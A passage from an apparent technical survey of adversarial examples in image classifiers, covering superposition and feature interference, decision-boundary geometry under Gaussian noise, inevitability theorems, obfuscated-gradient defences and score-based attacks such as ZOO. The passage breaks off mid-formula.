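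An attacker can choose combinations of features that rarely or never occur in the data. Features 2 and 5, whose directions lie on either side of feature 1's, are both active on about one input in 400. If both have an activation of 1, their directions add up to 0.62 times the direction of feature 1. After the correction, the output shows only feature 1, with an activation of 0.45, even though feature 1 is absent from the input.

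### Changing a decision through unrelated features

The same pentagon can serve as a classifier. Suppose each feature is the evidence for one class, the true class is the one with the most evidence, and the network picks the class with the largest readout. To change the answer from class 1 to class 2, an attacker has to raise (v₂ − v₁) · h. The most efficient perturbation under an L2 bound changes each feature in proportion to its alignment with v₂ − v₁.

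| Feature | Inner product with v₂ | Inner product with v₁ | Best relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.12 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −1.12 |

For an input with only feature 1 active, at 1, changing the features by (−0.14, 0.14, 0.22, 0, −0.22) is enough to give the two classes equal scores. The largest changes are to features 3 and 5, which belong to neither class. This perturbation has a length of 0.37, and class 1 still has by far the most evidence, 0.86 compared with 0.22 for the next highest. If activations cannot be negative, feature 5 has to stay at zero and the required length rises to 0.47.

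With five dimensions and perpendicular feature directions, only features 1 and 2 would affect this decision. The attacker would need a perturbation of length 0.71 to make the evidence for both classes equal. Any larger perturbation would also change the true class, so the result would not be an adversarial example.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. When n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared inner products of one feature's direction with all n directions, including itself, add up to n/m. A perturbation of length ε can therefore shift one readout by ε√(n/m). The factor √(n/m) is 1.58 for the pentagon and 1.40 for 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions. By this estimate, overlap between class directions makes an ImageNet classifier only moderately more sensitive, although its earlier layers may store many more features than there are classes.

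### Toy models with more or less superposition

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea by making the features of their reconstruction task sparser, which leads the network to store more of them. They allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of 10% of the average input's. Gradient attacks worked poorly because the ReLU units were almost always at zero, so they calculated the best attack on each feature from the weights and used the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The researchers were nonetheless hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

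Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, in which features share dimensions, may be the primary cause of adversarial vulnerability. Their first line of evidence is theoretical. Superposition would explain why perturbations look like noise, since an attacker changes many features whose only connection is that they overlap with the target. It would also explain why adversarial training lowers accuracy, since training that reduces superposition also reduces the number of features a network can store.

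For their second line of evidence, they trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions, varying the share of inputs on which each feature was active from 100% to 10%. They attacked with a single gradient step, after adding a little noise to avoid the problem of inactive ReLU units. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension. With the attack from the 2022 experiment, the correlation between the two was about 0.99.

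Making features sparser changes the inputs as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis expect the change in inputs to work against their result, because fewer active units should make an attack harder. Their third line of evidence avoids this problem by comparing networks trained on the same data. Adversarial training on an equal mix of clean and perturbed inputs reduced both vulnerability and the number of features per dimension. In the pair of networks they examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one.

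However, the number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability. Many adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Vulnerability also dipped where the networks stored features in pairs with exactly opposite directions. Each feature then overlaps with only one other, and the overlap is negative, so a ReLU removes the interference when only one of the pair is active.

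### A classifier with a narrow layer

The main experiment by Stevinson and colleagues resembles a larger version of the pentagon classifier. Each class has its own block of inputs, most of them zero, and the true class is the one whose block has the largest sum. The network compresses the inputs to h = Wₑx, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and computes the score of class c as w_c · h. Because the block sums determine the true class, the researchers could recompute it after every perturbation and count only attacks that left it unchanged.

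A perturbation δ raises the lead of class t over class s by (w_t − w_s)ᵀWₑδ. This is an inner product between δ and a fixed vector, so for a given L2 length it is largest when the two are parallel:

$$\delta\;\propto\;W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

The average cosine similarity between this prediction and the perturbations that PGD found was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random directions.

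The agreement shows that attacks use the overlaps, but not that the overlaps make the network vulnerable. The formula is the gradient of a linear function, so PGD should follow it closely in any linear classifier, with or without superposition. Experiments that vary the amount of superposition provide better evidence. The table gives accuracy under attack at ε = 0.2.

| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
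|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also gives each input more wrong classes it could be pushed into, which could make any classifier easier to fool. But the network with ten classes in five dimensions was more robust than the one with four classes in two, so the number of classes cannot fully explain the vulnerability. When the layer had one dimension per class, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example at any ε tested. In another test, the team forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not affect that class's inputs.

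These networks are linear until the final choice of the largest score, so interference can make even a linear model vulnerable. A linear network can use superposition here because it only has to rank the classes, whereas the reconstruction task requires it to recover exact values. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the output hardly changed the attacks, whose cosine similarity with the prediction was 0.96 for 30 classes and 0.92 for 90.

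Interference is one way for a linear classifier to end up with the wrong weights. In the pentagon, the attacker can leave features 1 and 2 untouched and still reach the boundary by raising feature 3 and lowering feature 5 by 0.31 each. This is a consistent attack as Vilucchio and colleagues define it, since the evidence for both classes stays the same. In their model, more data brings the learned weights closer to the true ones, but a two-dimensional layer cannot represent the true weights for five classes, however much data it trains on. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that their networks may keep using superposition even with unlimited data, because it is the best solution for sparse features. Vulnerability from interference therefore differs from the kind Nakkiran produced with memorised noise, which early stopping prevented.

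### Transfer through a shared arrangement

The best perturbation depends only on the inner products between feature directions. Applying the same rotation to every direction in a layer does not change these products, so two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation have the same weaknesses.

The attack can fail on a network that arranges the same features in a different order. Suppose a second network also places the five features on a pentagon, but in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. The attack on the first network lowers feature 1 and raises feature 2, which still favors class 2 over class 1 in the second. But it also raises feature 3 and lowers feature 5, which now favors class 1 by the same amount. The perturbation that brought the two classes level in the first network therefore leaves the gap between them unchanged in the second.

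Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which features tend to be active together. For each kind of data, they trained networks from different random weights to represent seven classes in two dimensions, then compared 45 pairs of networks. When the features were independent, the networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred from one network to the other. When the features came in pairs that were active together, 33% transferred. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

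Correlations in the data can therefore cause attacks to transfer between networks by giving the networks the same pattern of interference. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* reports a related result for networks that learn modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock. These networks represent numbers as waves of particular frequencies, and the paper finds that the overlap between two networks' features predicts how well attacks transfer between them.

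The direction of the best perturbation does not depend on how the attacker finds it. Stevinson and colleagues also ran SPSA, which estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, and the Square attack, which searches at random. On the network with 90 classes, the cosine similarity between the perturbation each attack found and the predicted one was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for SPSA and 0.55 for the Square attack. They treat these results as preliminary evidence.

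### Image classifiers

To look for the same pattern in image classifiers, the team inserted a narrow linear layer just before the class scores. The main model was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and processes them together. For each successful attack, they used the input gradients of the class scores to measure how far the perturbation pushed towards every class. They then compared this profile with the one predicted by the overlaps between class directions, excluding the original class and the class the attack produced.

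On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. An attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as expected from the overlaps. The two-dimensional transformer classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly, but a ResNet-50 showed the same trend with at least 94.5% accuracy at every width.

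Part of this trend follows from the measure. With a two-dimensional layer, two numbers determine the changes in all ten class scores, and the same is true of the predicted profile. Two profiles that both favour one class over another will then often agree on the remaining eight. The correlations show that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, but they don't show how much the overlaps contribute to its success.

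Accuracy under attack hardly changed with the layer's width. At ε = 2/255, the CIFAR-10 transformer classified 11.5% of perturbed images correctly with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12. Stevinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that reduced capacity does not explain the vulnerability, because narrowing the layer did lower accuracy on blurred and noisy images. The result also implies that overlap between class directions is not the main cause, since the network was almost as easy to fool with four fifths less overlap. The remaining weakness must come from elsewhere, possibly from interference in earlier layers.

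The researchers claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They expect it to matter most where capacity is scarce. The architecture is not the only possible source of scarcity. In transformers without the added layer, stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the two profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

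The shared arrangement is not universal either. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 placed the classes they found hard to tell apart, such as cats and dogs, close together, whatever their starting weights. Fine-tuning a transformer that had already trained on 14 million other images instead gave near 100% accuracy and classes evenly spaced in a random order. If attacks transfer because networks share an arrangement in the last layer, they should transfer less well between networks fine-tuned this way.

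### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition throughout a realistic network, so for their fourth line of evidence, Gorton and Lewis compared networks of different robustness and looked for differences in superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activations of ResNet-18 networks that others had trained on ImageNet with adversarial perturbations of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions and reconstructs each activation vector from only a few of them. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

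They also counted how many of these directions an image activates. In the last stage of the network, the average was 126 for clean images and 351 for PGD examples, as one would expect if attacks activate many interfering features. But FGSM examples activated only 128 on average.

Reconstruction error measures superposition only indirectly. It could also fall if adversarial training confines the activations to fewer dimensions, because an autoencoder could then reconstruct them more easily even if the features overlapped as much as before. This would be an alternative to reduced superposition, the only explanation Gorton and Lewis say they can think of.

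*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) got a different result using a different measure, the effective number of features. It estimates this number from the entropy of a sparse autoencoder's activations, which is high when many directions are active to a similar degree. Adversarial training reduced the number when the task was hard for the size of the network, but when the network had spare capacity, the number could increase while robustness improved. According to the paper, this contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It does contradict the version in which only the number of features matters, but a network could still store more features and be harder to attack if it arranged them to interfere less, as the dip for opposite pairs suggests.

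In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. He used the same toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplying 30 of the features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary training kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

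This set-up made the outcome likely. The strong features account for most of an input's length, so perturbations 10% as long as the average input were at least four times as large as the highest value a weak feature could take. Dropping the weak features also raised the loss only slightly, because reconstruction loss depends on squared errors and these features were 30 times smaller than the strong ones. The task also has no classes, so "non-robust" here means only that a feature is small, not that it helps to predict a label. The experiment shows that a network will drop features that an attacker can overwrite, but not that the features image classifiers drop are the ones Ilyas and colleagues described.

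### Between data patterns and model errors

Perturbations that exploit interference do not belong entirely to either category. When features are independent, activity in feature 3 is no more evidence for class 2 than for class 1. Raising it to make the network output "class 2" exploits an error in the network, so that part of the perturbation is an adversarial bug. The smaller changes to features 1 and 2 alter real evidence, and they make up 28% of the perturbation's squared length in the pentagon.

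Interference is harder to distinguish from predictive patterns when the data are correlated. If the classes form a ring and neighbours are often active together, activity in feature 3 makes class 2 more likely than class 1. If the network also places neighbouring features close together, an attack towards class 2 will raise feature 3, so the perturbation will contain a pattern that weakly predicts class 2. The high transfer rate in these data could therefore come from shared interference, shared use of predictive patterns, or both. Retraining a network on the perturbed inputs with the wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues did with photographs, would help to separate these two causes.

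Correlations can also give different networks the same interference. A perturbation that exploits it would transfer between them, like the shared bugs in the networks that Vardi and colleagues trained, even though it wouldn't help classify new inputs.

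## Random noise and the nearest error

Random noise rarely exposes a network's fragility. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each pixel, to the digits on which they had trained several classifiers. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in their two sigmoid networks, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% and 4.3% of the digits. Chosen perturbations with a root-mean-square change of only 0.058 and 0.065 per pixel made the same two networks misclassify every digit. Three linear classifiers misclassified between 11.3% and 22.7% of the digits under the stronger noise, but they already misclassified between 6.7% and 21.2% without it.

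A digit has 784 pixels, so multiplying these figures by √784 = 28 gives L2 lengths. The stronger noise has a length of about 8.4, and the chosen perturbations about 1.6 and 1.8. The noise moves the image about five times as far as needed to cause an error, yet the network usually still classifies the image correctly.

### A flat boundary under noise

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance r. Noise changes the answer only if it moves the image more than r towards the boundary, and movement parallel to the boundary has no effect. If each pixel's noise has standard deviation σ, the movement in any single direction is also Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ under noise is therefore

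$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad r=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √3072, or 5.54, which is 24 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of 0.17. The gap comes from the number of dimensions, for the same reason that random signs mostly cancel in a weighted sum while chosen signs add up.

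However, the formula does not fit the averages for the digits. With a single flat boundary 1.6 away, noise of 0.3 would cause about three errors in 100 million, but the actual rate is 5%. Boundaries with nine other classes could raise the predicted rate at most ninefold. But the formula describes a single image, and a few digits with much closer boundaries could account for most of the noise errors. Boundaries that bend around the image would also raise the rate. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing each image's error rate under noise with its distance to the boundary.

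### What curvature changes

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) asked in *Robustness of classifiers* how far an image must move in a random direction before its class changes. In d dimensions, typically about 1/√d of a random step is perpendicular to a flat boundary, so the image must move about √d times its distance to the nearest point on the boundary. That factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derived bounds with the same √d scaling for Gaussian and uniform noise and reported that they accurately predict the behaviour of deep networks.

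Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who picks the best perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required distance is then about √(d/m) times r. If the subspace has 1% as many dimensions as the input, the attacker needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too faint to see.

Curvature matters because these perturbations travel a long way parallel to the boundary before they cross it. Over a distance t, a boundary with radius of curvature R bends by about t²/2R. Here t is about r√(d/m), so the bend is about r²d/(2mR), which is small compared with r only if R is much larger than rd/m. The theorem's precise condition is on the smallest radius found when the largest possible ball is fitted against each point of the boundary from either side. This radius must be at least about 500 times r at m/d = 1/100, and at least 15,000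 times r for a single random direction in CIFAR-10. Noise reaches the boundary sooner than the flat formula predicts if the boundary wraps around the image, but has to go farther if the boundary bends away, and may then miss the error region altogether.

They compared the prediction with measurements on four networks, two small ones for digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. On average, the measured distance was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distance for subspaces with as few as 1% of the dimensions. They conclude that the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat. They infer this from the fit and from plots of two-dimensional slices, because the curvature in the theorem is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

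One demonstration restricted the perturbation to copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and scaled at random. A combination too faint to see made a network classify a photograph as a pineapple. The words have nothing to do with pineapples, but a small part of the combined pattern pointed across the decision boundary, which was enough to change the classification.

### Comparing noise with attacks, image by image

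In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the comparison that can't be settled from the digit averages. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which a network's error rate was 1%. They then used PGD to search for the nearest error and compared its distance with 2.33σ, the distance predicted for a flat boundary. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained ordinarily or on noisy images, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted.

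For one CIFAR-10 image, noise at σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, which implies a boundary 0.106 away. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12. The noisy errors were typically about 2.8 from the image, but averaging many of them produced an error only 0.33 away. Every noisy error has to cross the boundary, so averaging preserves the movement toward the boundary while the rest mostly cancels. The noise errors and the PGD error therefore seem to belong to one broad region, and PGD seems to find the point in it closest to the image.

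With a match of this kind, special pockets are not needed to explain why errors lie so close to an image. Pockets could still exist, because PGD gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error and could miss a narrow error region that is closer. The fit also varies. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the poodle boundary is at a distance of 0.25, and a targeted attack found it at 0.19. But an untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", at only 0.024. If that boundary were flat, the network should have classified 38% of the noisy copies as indris, but Ford and colleagues do not report the error rate under noise for that class.

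A nearest error much closer than the formula predicts would suggest a small or thin error region that noise seldom hits, as in the pockets conjecture, while one much farther away would suggest a boundary that curves around the image. For example, suppose a classifier is correct everywhere within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 still causes errors 1% of the time, because the noise vector is longer than 5.71 that often, but the nearest error is 5.71 away instead of the 0.23 that the formula predicts.

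The noisy copies themselves cannot stay far from errors in this way. In the example, a typical copy has already moved 5.54, so it lies only about 0.17 from an error. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of the error region, whatever its shape, and that a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance. Ford and colleagues found median distances close to that limit on five networks. These networks would have to make fewer errors in noise for the errors to lie farther from noisy images. Even at σ = 0.6, a median distance of 5 requires an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵.

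The digit network that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples withstands small perturbations of clean images better than an ordinary network, but it is less accurate under strong noise. With noise of 0.3, it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues explain that it had learned to threshold pixel values. A small change leaves a pixel on the same side of the threshold, whereas strong noise pushes many pixels across it.

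The match is also limited evidence of linearity, because a nonlinear function such as (w·x)³ can have a perfectly flat boundary even though its slope changes everywhere. Flat boundaries are therefore compatible with the large gradient changes that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured between images and their FGSM examples. The boundary's location also does not explain why training put it there or show whether a perturbation that crosses it carries a pattern of the data.

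### Adversarial examples as a failure under distribution shift

Noisy photographs come from a different distribution than the training photographs, so a model that misclassifies them is failing under distribution shift. In another of the *Distill* comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, two researchers argued that adversarial examples are the worst case of this general failure. Models rely on superficial patterns that predict the label in the training distribution, and they fail when an attacker, noise or fog corrupts those patterns. As evidence that such patterns are plentiful, they cite networks that were given only the finest detail of ImageNet photographs. The filtered images look uniformly grey to a person, but the networks classified 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes.

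On this view, researchers should stop treating small perturbations as a separate problem and test models on many kinds of shift, because protection against one kind can weaken a model against another. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 76.3% to 80.9%, but lowered it from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe contrast change and from 76.6% to 44.2% under the most severe fog. Testing in noise is also an easy way to check claimed defences. Several defences with obfuscated gradients gave no improvement in Gaussian noise, so this test would have exposed the problem early.

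Ilyas and colleagues largely agreed in their reply. They welcomed the result on fine detail as another case of models using predictive patterns that people cannot see, and accepted that robustness should cover more than small perturbations. Their reservation was that sensitivity to noise may come from useful non-robust features, whereas most researchers had treated it as a defect that better models would not have.

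Both sides can be right, because calling something a distribution shift describes the inputs on which a model fails without specifying which patterns the model used.

### Does high dimension make errors unavoidable?

A stronger claim than the link between noise and nearby errors is that every classifier in high dimensions must have adversarial examples. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this claim in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task with 500 dimensions. The two classes were concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when PGD started from random points on the inner sphere and stayed on that sphere, it found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

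"Adversarial Spheres" proved that for any model that misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. This is the flat-boundary formula with σ = 1/√n, the typical size of one coordinate on the sphere. An error rate of one in ten million gives 0.23 for n = 500, close to the measured distance. The theorem applies only to models that make some errors. A simpler network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples.

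Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the need for an initial error. Their argument for images runs as follows.

1. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and the classifier gives every point of the cube a label.
2. The classifier assigns at most half of the cube to the class in question. Only one class can break this condition.
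3. The other classes then fill at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality, all but a share e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within an L2 distance ε of them.
4. The images of the class are spread out, with a density at most U times that of uniformly random pixels. At most U times the share in step 3 can therefore be safe.

A random image of the class is thus misclassified already, or has a differently labelled point within ε, with probability at least

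$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If U is 1, fewer than one image in a million is safe at ε = 2, which is small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55 for CIFAR-10. But U is 1 only if the images are random static. If the images of a class used only half the range of each of their 3,072 numbers, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 26, almost the distance from a black image to a uniform mid-grey one. For an L∞ bound of 8/255, the formula gives no guarantee even when U is 1.

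The conclusion also applies to a perfect classifier, but in that case the nearby point really belongs to another class, so it is not an adversarial example.

Shafahi and colleagues recognise that the density assumption is critical. They considered digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels, which makes every image b times as long in the L2 norm. They proved that the perturbation length at which every classifier must fail on a given share of the images also grows by a factor of b. The unavoidable vulnerability therefore stays the same relative to the image's length, so more pixels alone do not make the task harder to solve robustly. Ordinarily trained networks were still easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to training. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer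 depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

### Whether real images are concentrated enough

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) reversed the argument, proving that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a region whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε). This is because a robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside its class's region, and removing a layer of thickness ε from a high-dimensional region removes almost all its volume. For data scaled to fit in a ball of radius 1, with n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, e^(−nε) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴.

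A robust classifier exists if the data are concentrated in tiny regions and the regions for different classes are far enough apart. Concentration alone is not enough, since two classes could occupy the same region. In one of their examples, the first class makes up half the data and lies at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 from the pole of a high-dimensional sphere, while the second class covers the rest of the sphere. A flat cut between them is robust because a perturbation of 0.01 can move only a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second across it. The bound for the sphere gives no guarantee here because the density at the pole is infinite.

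Because human vision is fairly robust, Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably concentrated. Their theorem does not contradict the earlier ones, because those assume spread-out data. It does not provide a general method for finding the robust classifier.

Measurements on real datasets also suggest that classifiers could be more robust. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for handwritten digits that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its test error did not require them to be that close. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) likewise concludes that concentration of measure, the geometric effect behind these theorems, is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

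In the most recent measurements, reported in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) reduced high-resolution photographs to a series of smaller sizes to vary the number of dimensions while keeping the content. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what most of the theorems assume. Adversarial examples still became easier to make, as the theorems predict, across a range of architectures, including networks built for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as resolution rose.

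The prediction can therefore hold where the proof does not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not determine whether the cause lies in how geometry interacts with the data or in the networks' architecture. The flat-boundary formula suggests one possible explanation. At a fixed noise level and error rate, the distance r does not depend on the number of pixels n, so the change per pixel shrinks as 1/√n. Measuring the error rate under noise at each resolution would show whether this accounts for the trend.

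## Attacks that use no gradient

A gradient-free attack searches for a misclassified input by submitting perturbed images to the model and using the returned scores or predicted class to choose the next perturbation. Gaussian noise also tests a network without using its gradient, but it doesn't search, because earlier results don't affect the next noisy copy. Researchers use gradient-free attacks on models whose weights they cannot see, and to check whether a network that withstands PGD is really robust.

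### When the gradient misleads

The gradient describes the effect of a very small step, but a perturbation covers a finite distance, so the gradient can mislead an attacker. A unit may be saturated, meaning its output is flat around the current input. Rounding may turn a tiny slope into exactly zero. If the model contains randomness, the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. If the loss has many separate peaks, repeated uphill steps can end on a low one.

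Saturation and rounding often occur together. A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. At z = 20 its slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but single-precision arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, which makes the computed slope exactly 0. Suppose the inputs are 784 pixels and each weight is either 0.25 or −0.25. Although the computed gradient is 0, changing every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that lowers z reduces z by 49, to −29, and the output falls from 1 to almost 0.

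Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained networks to saturate, using a penalty that pushed the input of every unit towards a flat part of its activation function. They started from the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that sums over many inputs make networks vulnerable, and took their remedy from biological neurons, whose branches respond like switches and so add up only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly. The greater nonlinearity seemed to protect the networks. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, three of them correctly classified 94.4% to 98.5% of handwritten digits, compared with 0% to 5.6% for ordinary networks and 81.7% to 91.0% for networks trained on FGSM examples.

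In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained similar networks and looked at their gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero. FGSM changes each pixel by ε times the sign of its gradient entry, so it left those images unchanged.

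They obtained a usable gradient by computing it in a copy of the network with less steep sigmoid units, then gave the perturbed image to the original network. For the ReLU network, they instead scaled down the inputs to the final softmax.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | FGSM with repaired gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
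| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

A single step was enough once it pointed in a useful direction, so the added nonlinearity in these networks had hidden the errors without removing them. The units still added up many inputs before saturating. Nayebi and Ganguli had also suggested that the networks were protected because most weights were close to zero and a few were very large. Such weights do help a linear classifier resist L∞ attacks, because the sum of their absolute values is smaller for the same Euclidean length. But the retrained networks had similar weights and still failed. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way.

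The original tests already gave reason for doubt. Nayebi and Ganguli also ran repeated gradient steps, in one case 30 million, without getting a saturated network to classify a 3 as a 7. These runs set no limit on the size of the perturbation, so it could have turned the 3 into an ordinary picture of a 7. The network classified about 97% of ordinary digits correctly, so successful perturbations existed that the search failed to find.

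### Defences that obscure the gradient

The analysis of nine defences that *GenAttack* cites is by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily deprives an attacker of useful gradients, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable.
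- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence changes the input or the network at random.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs one network many times in succession, which makes the whole computation extremely deep.

They built a workaround for each kind. Against shattered gradients, the attacker runs the defence unchanged to get the output but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the derivative. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Against very deep computations, the attacker can search over a different variable that a well-behaved function maps to the image. The table gives results at an L∞ bound of 0.031, about 8/255.

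| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding is relevant to the dispute over linearity because its developers wanted to stop networks from behaving linearly. It replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 turns the seventh digit into a one. The derivative is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Once the gradient was repaired, the encoding gave no measurable protection by itself. Combined with adversarial training, it did worse than adversarial training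 alone, which kept 47% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues suggest that training against a weak attack had left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

They also list five signs that a test of robustness has failed because of its gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated ones.
- Attacks without access to the model's gradient succeed more often than attacks with it.
- An attack with no limit on size does not reach 100% success.
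- Random sampling within the bound finds adversarial examples where gradient steps find none.
- Success does not rise as ε grows.

The saturated digit networks showed the third sign. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed the second, since perturbations made for another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the developers' direct attack left it at 80%. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. By repairing the gradients, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the team could not reduce the robustness that their developers had claimed. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), research on randomised defences now has to include checks for obfuscated gradients.

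### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees only the class scores can measure the slope instead of computing it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, do this with central differences. For input number i they evaluate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\;\approx\;\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

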